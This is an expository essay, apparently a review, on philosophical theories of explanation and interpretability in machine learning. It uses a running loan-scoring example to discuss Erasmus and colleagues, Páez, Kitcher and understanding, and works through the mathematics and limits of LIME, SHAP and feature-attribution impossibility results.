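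Under this kind of definition, the same model can be interpretable to one person and not to another. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) gives the example of a student who can only imagine models in which each input makes its own separate contribution, and a researcher who can also imagine more complicated ones. A model of the more complicated kind is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

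This student would make mistakes with the loan formula. Near the refused applicant's case, each additional thousand euros of income adds 6 points and each additional thousand of debt subtracts 40. If the student assumes that this holds for everyone, they would predict 240 + 240 − 160 = 320 points and an approval for someone with an income of 80 thousand euros and a debt of 8 thousand. But the formula gives 80 × 2 = 160, so the bank refuses.

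Interpretability therefore seems to be a relation between a model and a person. Leblanc accepts that it depends on the person but concludes that it is a matter of opinion, which doesn't follow. Whether a shoe fits depends on the foot, but it is still a fact. Similarly, the student either can or cannot predict what the formula will do, and anyone can test this by asking for a prediction.

It is still useful to describe a model's interpretability without saying for whom, because a bank can't test whether every future applicant understands a model before choosing it. If a network is so large that nobody could follow it, calling it "uninterpretable" is harmless because that is true for everyone. But the label doesn't work for models that some people can follow and others can't.

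Sokol and Flach regard a drawing of a small decision tree as both transparent and explainable to someone who knows how to read it. As the tree grows, many people can no longer reason about the drawing, so it stops explaining anything to them. Software can then help by finding a similar case with a different outcome. Small trees can also mislead. Sokol and Flach cite research in which people without technical expertise wrongly assumed that the first question in a tree was the most important one. A bank that uses a small tree therefore still needs to check how its applicants understand it.

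### Whether an explanation has to be understood

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions of "explanation" from software engineering. The strictest requires the information to make any representative of a target group understand what is being explained, while the weakest requires only that it contribute to the recipient's understanding. The paper first adopts the weakest requirement, then strengthens it in a final definition of an explanation as provably correct information that measurably contributes to understanding.

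Other definitions do not require the recipient to understand the explanation. *GFGE* requires that someone intend the account to make an outcome understandable. Fleisher requires that the account put the stakeholder in a position to understand, and for Hempel and Oppenheim the audience does not matter.

Suppose the bank sends its reply about logarithms to an applicant who has never learned about them. The reply can be an explanation according to Hempel and Oppenheim, and it is one under *GFGE* if the bank meant to be understood. According to Fleisher and to Leue and colleagues, it is not an explanation for this applicant. If the bank instead sends a clear letter about the 1,500 euros and the applicant throws it away unread, Fleisher could still call the letter an explanation, since the applicant was in a position to understand the refusal, but Leue and colleagues could not, because it contributed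 nothing.

The difference matters if the bank has a duty to explain its decisions. If an explanation must increase understanding, the bank has not met its duty until the applicant has read the letter and learned something from it. If an explanation only has to put the applicant in a position to understand, a clear letter is enough, but the letter about logarithms is not.

The means-end view judges explanations by whether people come to understand, but it can do this without making understanding part of the definition, so it need not favour the strictest one. Leue and colleagues concede that their additional requirements are not necessary for explanations, and include them because explanations based on false information are undesirable. It seems better to keep the definition broad and say that some explanations are false and others fail to help. Otherwise, a researcher who found that applicants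 learned nothing from the bank's letters would have to conclude that the letters were not explanations, when the useful finding is that they were bad ones.

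## Interpretation as turning one explanation into an easier one

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, agree with Hempel and Oppenheim that an explanation is still an explanation if nobody understands it. They argue that neural networks already have explanations, and that people only lack versions they can understand. They use "interpretation" to mean producing such a version, and interpretability is the possibility of doing so. The means-end view treats an explanation as a tool, whereas this view treats it as the starting point for an explanation that is easier to understand. On both views the final aim is understanding.

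Erasmus and colleagues begin with a puzzle about medical AI. Many people believe that AI systems become less explainable as they become more accurate, because hard problems require complex networks. Many also believe that doctors can judge whether a system is trustworthy only if someone can explain it. Together, these beliefs imply that the more accurate a system is, the less doctors can tell whether to trust it, even though accuracy should be a reason to trust it. Erasmus and colleagues think the puzzle comes from confusing explanation with understanding.

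### Four accounts of explanation applied to a network

Erasmus and colleagues apply four theories of explanation from the philosophy of science to a network that estimates breast density from mammograms. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained the 18-layer network on 41,479 images. In clinical use, it agreed with experts 90 per cent of the time when choosing among four categories, from fatty to dense.

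Philosophers call Hempel and Oppenheim's theory deductive-nomological because the explanandum must follow logically from particular facts and at least one law. For example, the law that magnets attract ferrous metals explains why a steel ball moves when someone puts a magnet near it. For the mammogram network, the explanans consists of all the network's weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. Anyone who did the calculation would get the network's answer.

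Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers events that a law makes probable but not certain. A mutation in the BRCA1 gene makes breast cancer more probable, so it can help explain why a patient has the disease. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain why the network is usually right. They treat details of the training procedure as statistical laws and the nature of the training images as the particular facts. Together, these are supposed to make accurate answers probable.

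In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. That structure consists of processes, such as sound waves, that carry a physical mark through space and time, and interactions in which these processes change one another. In noise cancellation, for example, a sound wave interacts with its mirror image. In the neural network, signals pass from neuron to neuron and combine until the last layer outputs a category.

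The new mechanists explain a phenomenon by describing the parts of a mechanism and what each part does, from a starting condition to an end condition, without gaps. For example, biologists explain how cells make proteins by describing ribosomes, RNA and their activities. In a neural network that classifies images, the parts are neurons and layers, which receive and send signals, and the mechanism starts with an image and ends with a category. The description could continue down to the computer's circuits, but mechanists stop at the level that their discipline treats as unproblematic, and Erasmus and colleagues see no reason to go below the neurons.

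### Why complexity does not remove an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues' central thesis is that making an explanation more complex never makes the phenomenon it explains less explainable. They call this the indefeasibility of explanation.

Suppose the bank rounds debts to the nearest 100 euros and replaces its formula with 101 rules, one for each possible debt. One rule requires applicants who owe 4,000 euros to have an income of at least 50,000. The refusal follows from this rule just as it follows from the formula. The rule book is much harder to learn, but an explanation that uses more laws is still a deduction. Adding parts to a mechanism likewise doesn't change the kind of explanation it provides. On the statistical account, additional facts can make an explanation worse by making the explanandum less probable, but the reasoning is still of the same kind.

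Irrelevant additions don't invalidate an explanation, but false ones can. Philosophers illustrate this with hexed salt, which is salt that someone has put a spell on. If an explanation of why salt dissolves also mentions that hexed salt dissolves, it is a worse explanation but still an explanation. If it claims that only hexed salt dissolves, it fails, because ordinary salt dissolves too.

Erasmus and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not trade off against explainability. Any trade-off would be between accuracy and understanding, which depends on the person as well as the explanation.

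Even this weaker trade-off may be avoidable. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that neural networks are difficult to understand but deny that neuroscientists who use them face a fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, cites results suggesting that interpretable models can predict about as well as black boxes on tabular data, the kind a lender usually has.

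### Three ways to classify an interpretation

An interpretation turns an explanation that someone finds difficult into another that should be easier. Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations as total or partial, global or local, and approximative or isomorphic.

A **total** interpretation changes every part of an explanation: the explanans, the explanandum and the reasoning that connects them. Suppose the bank's computer records the refusal as "x = 40, z = 4, so s = 240; s < 300, so y = 0". An analyst who replaces the symbols with "income", "debt", "score" and "refused" changes every part. The new explanation is about why the bank refused the loan, rather than why y is 0. It helps the analyst understand the original only because the analyst knows that "y = 0" stands for a refusal. Without such a link, an explanation of one thing would not help anyone understand another.

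A **partial** interpretation keeps part of the original explanation fixed, usually the explanandum. "With your debt you need an income of 50,000 euros, and you have 40,000" still explains the refusal, but with a different explanans. The bank could also keep the formula and the refusal and change only the reasoning, for example by multiplying 40 by 6 instead of adding 40 six times. Simplifying the reasoning matters more when it is too long for anyone to hold in mind, as in the computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map.

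An interpretation is **local** relative to another explanation if it explains only some of the things that the other explains. The formula explains the bank's decision about every applicant. The rule for people who owe 4,000 euros explains only some of these decisions, so it is local relative to the formula. But the rule is global relative to an explanation of the single refusal. With this definition, we don't have to decide how small a region must be to count as local. A local explanation can be exactly true, as this rule is for everyone it covers.

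An **approximative** interpretation replaces the model's function with one that gives similar results. The student who could only imagine separate contributions from income and debt was in effect using this approximation, which is close to the loan formula near the refused applicant:

score ≈ 6 × income − 40 × debt + 160

For an income of 45 and a debt of 3, the approximation gives 310 and the bank's formula gives 315, so both lead to approval. One of Erasmus and colleagues' measures of similarity is the squared difference between the two functions, summed over all inputs. This input adds 25 to the sum. For an income of 30 and a debt of 1, the approximation gives 300 and the formula gives 270. This input adds 900, and the approximation wrongly predicts an approval.

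An **isomorphic** interpretation keeps the structure of an explanation and expresses it in a more familiar form. The bank's reply about logarithms needs one. Raising 10 to the power of 2.38 gives about 240, and to the power of 2.48 about 300, so the bank can turn the reply back into the formula with only rounding error. Erasmus and colleagues point out that someone can understand one of two equivalent explanations without understanding the other, which is why translating can help.

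They stretch the idea of isomorphism when they apply it to a decision tree that imitates a network's outputs almost perfectly, because the tree may reach those outputs in a different way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish between an explanation that matches a model's outputs and one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. A tree that matches the outputs is enough for an applicant who wants to predict decisions, but an engineer who wants to know how the network makes them needs the steps to match too.

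The theory does not specify what makes an explanation easier to understand, a question Erasmus and colleagues leave to the social sciences. Treating interpretation as a relation between two explanations lets us compare them and see what the easier one leaves out. For example, comparing the formula with "you need an income of 50,000 euros" shows that the second no longer includes how debt affects the decision.

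### Is the thesis trivial or false?

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez (2024) argues that the indefeasibility thesis is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, whether or not anyone can describe it, then every output has an explanation and the thesis is trivial. If an explanation is a true description of what produced the output, Páez thinks the thesis is false, because people can't always give such a description of a neural network.

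Erasmus and colleagues reject the trivial reading. They say that people who call for explainable AI want explanations that scientists can give, not the causes themselves. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can write a true explanation of a network's output.

Páez doubts this partly because nobody can verify a network's parameters. Very different parameter settings can fit the training data equally well, and even unlimited data may not single one out. Computer scientists call such a model non-identifiable. Páez concludes that it is impossible to tell which of the equivalent models produced a given output.

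Non-identifiability limits what people can infer from data, but it doesn't prevent them from reading the parameters of the model in use. Suppose another bank doubles every score and approves applications from 600 instead of 300. The two banks would make identical decisions, so an applicant who saw every decision could not tell which formula either bank uses. But an analyst with access to the bank's files could look up the formula. Similarly, engineers can swap two hidden neurons in a network, together with their connections, without changing any output, but the file that stores the network lists the neurons in one order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers know a network's parameters exactly and can repeat any experiment on it perfectly.

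Páez's argument does hold for people who have no access to the parameters, such as the applicant or the users of a proprietary model, because they cannot verify a description of the network's internals. But someone else may be able to, so the argument doesn't show that the network has no explanation.

A similar problem arises when researchers try to turn the parameters into something simpler. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two research teams explained how the same model performs the same task. Both explanations seemed valid, but their mechanisms were incompatible. So researchers who agree on the parameters may still disagree about which easier explanation is right. This is a more serious problem for Erasmus and colleagues, because the easier explanations are the ones people are supposed to understand.

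Páez also argues that a network's inputs interact in such complicated ways that no single lawlike statement could relate them to the output. But the loan formula is a single short statement even though the effect of debt in it depends on income, so the obstacle must be the amount of interaction. Erasmus and colleagues already accept that more interaction makes explanations harder to understand.

Páez has a better argument about laws. Hempel required laws to be general and excluded statements that merely sum up a finite number of particular facts. Páez thinks a description of a trained network is such a summary, because it lists the values of individual weights in one custom-made system.

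The bank's formula has some features of a law. Unlike a coincidence, such as everyone on a certain school board being bald, it covers people who have not yet applied and implies what would have happened if the applicant had earned more. But it is still about one bank. We could try to remove the bank by restating the law as "Any system that multiplies income by (10 minus debt), and approves scores of 300 or more, refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 4." The bank's use of such a system would then be one of the particular facts. The general statement, however, would be a truth of arithmetic, not a law of nature.

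So Páez seems right that Hempel's account does not apply to networks exactly as it does to magnets. It is less clear why this should matter to the applicant, who still gets a true account from which the refusal follows.

The inductive-statistical account is the least convincing of the four. Páez objects that a network's general reliability does not explain how it reached any particular answer, and that it is unclear how details of a training procedure could be statistical laws. Erasmus and colleagues avoid the first objection only by explaining the network's accuracy instead of its individual answers. However, Páez is inconsistent about whether networks are random. When discussing laws, Páez suggests that a bank's model might give different predictions for the same inputs, but when discussing statistics, Páez relies on trained models not behaving randomly. Retraining may give the bank a different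 model, but each trained model is a fixed function.

Páez rejects the two causal accounts because a network is mathematical. Its neurons pass on numbers, which do not carry physical marks. The causes and effects are in the computer's circuits, not in the model itself. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, agrees that the causal-mechanical account does not strictly apply, but argues that a model's output still depends on its input, since a different input could have given a different output, and that this dependence is enough for an explanation. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more willing to look for mechanisms. They want AI researchers to adopt the strategies life scientists use to discover how organisms work.

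Both sides may be right, each about a different thing to be explained. The arithmetical fact that 40 × 6 is 240 has no causes. But the bank's refusal of a loan on a Tuesday is an event, and one of its causes was a computer running the formula. The applicant is asking about the event, so a causal explanation is appropriate, provided the computer was working properly.

Páez does not show that people who have a network's parameters cannot give true explanations of its outputs. But Erasmus and colleagues' account of interpretation has a problem. They think an explanation must accurately represent the world, yet interpretation can produce an approximation, which is usually somewhat inaccurate. If the approximation gives a score of 310 and the true score is 315, the result may not be an explanation by their own standard. They could answer that the score really is about 310, but they would then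 need to say how close is close enough.

### Whether a simpler explanation exists

Erasmus and colleagues left out an influential account by Philip Kitcher, who thinks that scientists explain by using a few patterns of argument to derive many different phenomena. Newton's laws, for example, apply to planets, projectiles and tides. Prasetya points out in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* that complexity does matter on this account. An explanation that needs more kinds of premises to reach the same conclusions unifies less, and is therefore less explanatory. The mammogram network needs a huge number of premises, one for each weight and connection, and yields only classifications of breast tissue.

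Kitcher's account also gives a more natural result for the bank's two ways of stating its policy. By that account, the formula is preferable to the 101 rules because it yields the same decisions from a single pattern.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply in *Interpretability and Unification* that an explanation that unifies little may be unimpressive but is still an explanation. This saves their thesis but makes it less interesting. If any deduction counts as an explanation, however little it unifies, a network is explainable in a sense that hardly anyone was asking about. They add that methods for interpreting networks are themselves unifying, because researchers can use the same method on many networks. Such methods may unify the study of networks, but a doctor wants an explanation of one network's answer.

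Räz disagrees with them more directly. A description of the whole model, its training and all of its data could in principle answer the question of why the model gave an output, but for Räz it would not be an explanation, because nobody could grasp it. Explanations need to be both graspable and true, and these requirements conflict, since people usually make an account graspable by leaving things out or distorting them. In science, the scientific community must be able to grasp an explanation, but not every individual has to, so an explanation that uses logarithms would presumably qualify.

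This is partly the dispute over whether something must be understood to be called an explanation, since both sides would agree that the complete description is useless to a patient. A more substantial question is whether a network has any explanation that is both short and true.

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn argues that this depends on what the network has learned. Researchers trained a network to add numbers as people do on a clock face, where 10 + 5 is 3. They showed it some of the possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing. At first, the network got almost all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others, so it had only memorised answers. After much more training, it suddenly got nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers examined its internal computation and found that it now treated addition as a combination of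 rotations, a single procedure that works for every pair.

Before the change, a faithful explanation of the network's answers would have been little better than a list of them, but afterwards a short explanation was possible. Freeborn therefore thinks that Prasetya is right about some networks, and Erasmus and Brunet about others. Memorising is the more common result, because once a network gets its training examples right, ordinary training does not push it towards a simpler method. In this experiment, the researchers also penalised large parameters, which did push the network towards a simpler solution.

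This is an important addition to Erasmus and colleagues' theory. They attribute differences in understanding largely to the recipient, but if a network has merely memorised its answers, no recipient, however clever, can have a short and faithful explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly connect understanding with compression. People understand a set of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce it, and purely random observations have no such description. Being short is not enough, however, since a compressed computer file is usually no easier to understand than the original.

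### Whether understanding requires an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues say that recent philosophical accounts of understanding all require a person who understands something to have an explanation of it. The accounts differ on what else the person needs.

- **Henk de Regt** requires the explanation to come from an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating exactly. An applicant meets a similar standard if they can see from the loan formula that additional debt costs high earners more points.
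- **Michael Strevens** requires people to "grasp" a correct explanation, which means being in a certain psychological state.
- **Kareem Khalifa** also requires grasping, but describes it as a cognitive state that resembles scientific knowledge.

An explanation alone is not enough, because people can repeat one without understanding it. De Regt gives the example of a student who correctly answers that global warming happens because of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The student knows why the planet is warming but does not understand why, because they have no idea how carbon dioxide causes warming.

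*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) develops a logic that treats this as a difference of degree. At the lowest level, a person has an explanation. Everyday understanding also requires an explanation of how the first one explains what it does. Scientists may reach higher levels, and ideal understanding requires all of them. An applicant who hears "we refused you because of your debt" is at the lowest level, and reaches the next by learning how debt reduces the score. The logic also ranks vague explanations, such as "it was your income or your debt", below specific ones.

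Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski define understanding as the ability to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different. This definition may be closer to the other accounts than it seems, since Khalifa (2015), in *EMU defended*, denies that an account based on explanations has to take an overly restrictive view of the role of abilities.

People can understand something without anyone having explained it. The bank's analyst can understand the refusal just by reading the formula, though the analyst could easily explain it by deriving it from the formula. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski suggests that people can also understand things through maps and diagrams, without putting them into statements. Someone who knows the New York subway from its map may never have described it in words, but we would doubt that they understood it if they couldn't say why a certain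 journey requires a change of trains. So it seems that people who understand something can usually explain it, at least roughly.

Páez wants to go further and replace explanation with understanding as the field's goal. Researchers could then test whether people can use a system successfully instead of arguing about what counts as an explanation. Success might mean predicting what the system will do, repairing it, or even gaming it, depending on the user. Páez argues that a simplified model can provide such understanding without being strictly true, as long as it is "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

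This fits the means-end view well, because in both the value of an explanation depends on what it does for people. But Páez's case for relaxing the requirement of truth is weaker for machine learning than for most other subjects. One reason Páez gives is that many statements about what would have happened are impossible to verify. A bank, however, can check such statements about its model by running it again with a different input, which Buijsman notes is usually the easiest way to find out what a model would do.

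Successful use can also be a misleading sign of understanding. Someone with a complete list of the bank's decisions could answer any question about a hypothetical applicant without noticing the rule behind the decisions. De Regt's requirement would exclude this person, who cannot foresee a decision without looking it up.

An explanation can be false and still lead to success. Suppose the bank inaccurately tells the refused applicant that it lends to everyone who earns at least 50,000 euros. The applicant believes this, finds a better-paid job, applies again with the same debt, and gets the loan. The applicant now has good reason to keep believing the false explanation.

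## Simplified models offered as explanations

The bank's false claim that it lends to everyone who earns at least 50,000 euros is a simplified model of its formula. The claim gives the right decision for anyone with a debt of 4,000 euros and the wrong one for many people with other debts. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that most methods of explaining black boxes produce such simplified models. A simplified model can be accurate about the person who receives it and still mislead them about other cases, unless they know which cases it applies to.

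### Approximations as scientific models

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these simplified models to the ones scientists use. Engineers rely on Newtonian physics for most everyday work, although it breaks down at very large and very small scales. GPS satellites, for example, would be too inaccurate if their designers ignored general relativity. Physicists know where Newton's laws stop being useful, but a loan applicant usually doesn't know where a simplified model of the bank's formula does. Calling the model an "explanation" also suggests that it is reliable.

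Take again the linear approximation to the loan formula:

score ≈ 6 × income − 40 × debt + 160

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a complex one. This surrogate takes the slopes at the refused applicant's case, +6 for income and −40 for debt, and applies them to everyone. For someone with an income of 100 and a debt of 9, it predicts 600 − 360 + 160 = 400 points, an approval, but the original formula gives 100 × 1 = 100, a clear refusal.

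The philosopher Mary Hesse sorted the properties of a scientific model by how they relate to the real thing, and Mittelstadt and colleagues apply this to explanations. A positive analogy is a property that the model and the real thing share. In both the surrogate and the formula, the score rises with income and falls with debt. A negative analogy is a property on which they differ. The surrogate approves someone with a debt of 10 if they earn 90, whereas the formula gives that person 0 points at any income. A neutral analogy is a property that may or may not match. To an applicant who sees only the surrogate, almost everything about it is neutral. They can't tell, for instance, whether debt would still cost them 40 points per thousand after a pay rise. (It would cost more.)

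The loan formula is short enough to calculate the surrogate's error exactly. The surrogate overestimates the score by the change in income multiplied by the change in debt, both measured from the refused applicant. For the person with an income of 100 and a debt of 9, the error is 60 × 5 = 300 points. If only one input changes, the error is zero, so the surrogate correctly predicts that a debt of 2.5 or an income of 50 would have been enough. But if the applicant finds a job that pays 65,000 euros and borrows another 2,000 for a car, the surrogate predicts 310 points and an approval, while the formula gives 260 and a refusal.

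Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a trade-off between an approximation's simplicity, the size of the domain it covers and its accuracy there. If the bank offers the surrogate only for incomes within 5,000 euros of the applicant's and debts within 1,000, its error is at most 5 points. If the bank extends these limits to 20,000 and 3,000, the error can reach 60 points. The bank could remove the error everywhere by adding a term for the product of the two changes, but the result would be the original formula in a longer form.

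Researchers can't write down a simplified model's error this neatly when it approximates a real black box, so they have to measure it. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers generally avoid testing their approximations and describing the domains where they are reliable. They think approximations can be very useful to developers and technicians who know the limits and can use a good one to answer many "what if" questions. They doubt that approximations are much use to the people the system makes decisions about.

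### How LIME fits a local model

The best-known method for building local surrogates is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) designed it to work on any model, using only the model's outputs. LIME makes many altered copies of the input and runs the black box on each. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, then fits a simple model, usually a linear one with few features, to the results.

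More exactly, LIME looks for the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, x is the input and Ω measures how complex g is. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ is a simplified description of each copy, such as a list of the words it still contains. D is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weights shrink with distance. A copy at distance σ counts 37 per cent as much as the original, and one at twice that distance counts less than 2 per cent as much.

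Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a system that classified internet posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The system was right about 94 per cent of the posts it had not seen in training, which makes it look trustworthy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class. A surrogate can therefore reveal a serious fault without describing the whole system accurately.

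The result depends on which copies LIME makes. If it drew copies of the loan application evenly around the applicant, it would find the slopes +6 and −40. If it drew them evenly around a more typical applicant, with an income of 50 and a debt of 2, and weighted them equally, it would find +8 and −50. Giving nearby copies more weight would bring the slopes closer to the applicant's own. A recipient who sees only the slopes can't tell how much they reflect the bank's formula and how much the sampling.

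With more complicated models, even the sign of a feature's weight can depend on how large a region LIME considers. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, reproduces an example in which linear explanations of a single prediction give the same feature a positive, negative or zero weight as the region grows. Watson recommends checking how each weight and its margin of error vary with the size of the region, and giving up on a linear explanation if they vary a lot. The usual statistical formulas for margins of error do not apply to LIME, and estimating them by repeated sampling would make LIME much slower.

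Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. A model may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no linear explanation is faithful, but LIME can estimate how well its surrogate fits the altered copies of the input and report this to the user. The simplified description of the input can also be too crude. For images, LIME greys out patches to see which ones matter. This method cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is spread across the whole image.

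### How SHAP divides up a score

Greying out a patch or deleting a word is a natural way to remove it, but there is no natural way to remove someone's salary. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a method can only replace it with a different salary, and that it is unclear which one to choose. This choice is especially important for SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based on a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP compares a prediction with a baseline and divides the difference among the features. The share of feature i is

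φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The last bracket is the effect of switching feature i from the baseline's value to the applicant's. The fraction before it is the proportion of possible orders in which exactly the features in S are switched before i. SHAP thus switches the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each feature's effect over those orders.

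The loan model has two features, so the features can be put in only two orders. Suppose the bank compares the refused applicant with someone who has an income of 50 and a debt of 2, and then with someone who has an income of 60 and a debt of 3.

| | Baseline: income 50, debt 2 | Baseline: income 60, debt 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's score | 400 | 420 |
| Effect of income, switched first or second | −80 or −60 | −140 or −120 |
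| Effect of debt, switched first or second | −100 or −80 | −60 or −40 |
| SHAP value of income | −70 | −130 |
| SHAP value of debt | −90 | −50 |

In each column, the two SHAP values add up to the difference between the baseline's score and the applicant's score of 240. But debt matters more in the first comparison, and income matters more in the second. The bank could truthfully send either ranking, and an applicant told "your debt mattered most" would not know that a different comparison reverses the ranking.

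Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP values are the only additive contributions with three desirable properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the contributions and the baseline's output add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is missing from the input contributes nothing.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature has at least as large an effect as before, whatever the other features are, its contribution does not fall.

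This theorem assumes that someone has already decided what a "missing" feature is, so it does not settle which baseline to use. Lundberg and Lee use the model's average prediction. That is a sensible default, but the resulting explanation covers why the applicant scored differently from the average person, which may not be what the applicant asked. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that in images, a grey baseline makes grey pixels seem to have no effect, while a blurred copy of the image makes the model seem to ignore colour.

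When features are correlated, SHAP's values also depend on how missing features are filled in. Suppose the bank's files include each applicant's postcode, which the formula doesn't use, and people in some postcodes earn more. If SHAP fills in a missing income with the average for everyone, the postcode gets a value of zero. If it uses the average for people with the same postcode, the postcode gets some of the credit because it helps to predict income. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the second method but usually calculate it using the first, by assuming that features are independent.

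Watson argues that both ways can be right, because the first describes the model and the second describes the people or events that the model is about. An auditor who suspects a bank of using postcodes needs the first, while a doctor who trusts a diagnostic system and wants to learn about the disease needs the second. However, the first treats features as independent, which can produce impossible cases. Watson gives the example of a method that tests the importance of pregnancy by having a model make predictions about pregnant men. The model may do badly on them simply because its training data included none.

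LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee show that fitting a linear model to copies of an input with some features switched off, as LIME does, gives SHAP values if the copies are weighted in a certain way. They criticise LIME because its weights are chosen by rule of thumb and do not guarantee local accuracy or consistency. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply in effect that no weighting is better in principle, since each assumes something about which copies matter. This seems right, because the properties of SHAP only help someone who needs them, and an applicant who wants to know what to change has no particular need for contributions that add up to a total.

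### What attributions leave open

Feature attribution methods give each feature a number for its part in a prediction. A feature with a SHAP value of zero can still matter, and increasing a feature with a positive SHAP value can lower the score, although people often assume otherwise. The loan model shows both cases. Against a baseline with an income of 60 and a debt of 4, the applicant's debt gets a SHAP value of 0 because it equals the baseline's, but paying off 1,500 euros would still reverse the refusal. Against a baseline with an income of 50 and a debt of 6, the applicant's debt gets +90 because it is lower than the baseline's, but more debt would still lower the score.

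A careful reader could avoid these mistakes by checking the baseline, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that care is not enough for complicated models. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes on the way from the baseline to the input.

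Two hypothetical banks illustrate the idea behind the proof. Both score applicants only on income, giving 240 points for 40,000 euros and 360 points for 60,000 euros. For an applicant who earns 40,000 euros, with 60,000 euros as the baseline, any complete method must give income an attribution of −120 at both banks. At the first bank, the score rises steadily between the two incomes. At the second, it falls until income reaches 45,000 euros and then climbs steeply. A pay rise of 3,000 euros would therefore raise the applicant's score at the first bank and lower it at the second, although the attributions are identical.

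Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen for any local behaviour and any attribution, provided that the possible models include fairly flexible ones, such as neural networks, and the baseline includes cases outside the region of interest. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. Specificity is how reliably the test keeps a true hypothesis, such as "more income would help", and sensitivity is how reliably it rejects the hypothesis when an alternative is true. A perfect test scores 1 on both, while a coin toss scores 0.5 on both, for a total of 1. They prove that no way of reading complete and linear attributions can guarantee a total above 1.

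This worst-case result does not imply that attributions are useless in practice. It also doesn't apply if people know enough about the model to rule out the problematic alternatives. An applicant who knew that scores never fall as income rises could rule out the second bank's behaviour. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that attributions performed poorly on average. In one family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution did not match the direction of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the models.

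They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. For each, they trained ten neural networks, picked 20 examples, and changed one feature at a time in small steps to see how each network responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the feature made much difference. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

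Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then running the model many times to answer it. For example, a bank can tell an applicant whether a pay rise would help by entering the higher income and checking the score. This requires access to the model, as LIME and SHAP do. The same idea leads to counterfactual explanations, which report a change that would have altered the decision.

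### Disagreement between methods

If a bank ran several attribution methods on one refusal, it would probably get several different answers. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a study of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They argue that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Every method depends on choices about what it means for a feature to be missing, what to compare the input with, or which nearby cases count, and users rarely see these choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report them.

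They go too far in describing Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proof that methods must disagree. The theorem is about what people can infer from an attribution, and it would hold even if everyone used SHAP. But they are right that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct often makes no sense. The slopes of +6 and −40 and the SHAP values of −70 and −90 are all correct answers to different questions about the loan formula.

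Other disagreements are harder to excuse because they arise by chance. LIME and the most general version of SHAP rely on random samples, so they can give different results for the same input on different runs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares this noise with the effect of giving a model ages in bands instead of exact numbers. Using bands reversed between 0.8 and 5.8 per cent of the model's classifications, but materially changed the SHAP explanation in most cases. The shift in the SHAP value for age was larger than the noise in all six conditions tested. For LIME, the shift was larger than the noise in only two conditions, so in the other four a user could not distinguish a real change from chance. The SHAP result is less worrying than it sounds, because the explanations partly reflected the different inputs.

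Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that the type of model affects which features SHAP credits, even when the models make the same predictions. A faithful method should give different explanations if the models work differently, but this means an applicant's explanation may depend on a technical choice that made no difference to the decision.

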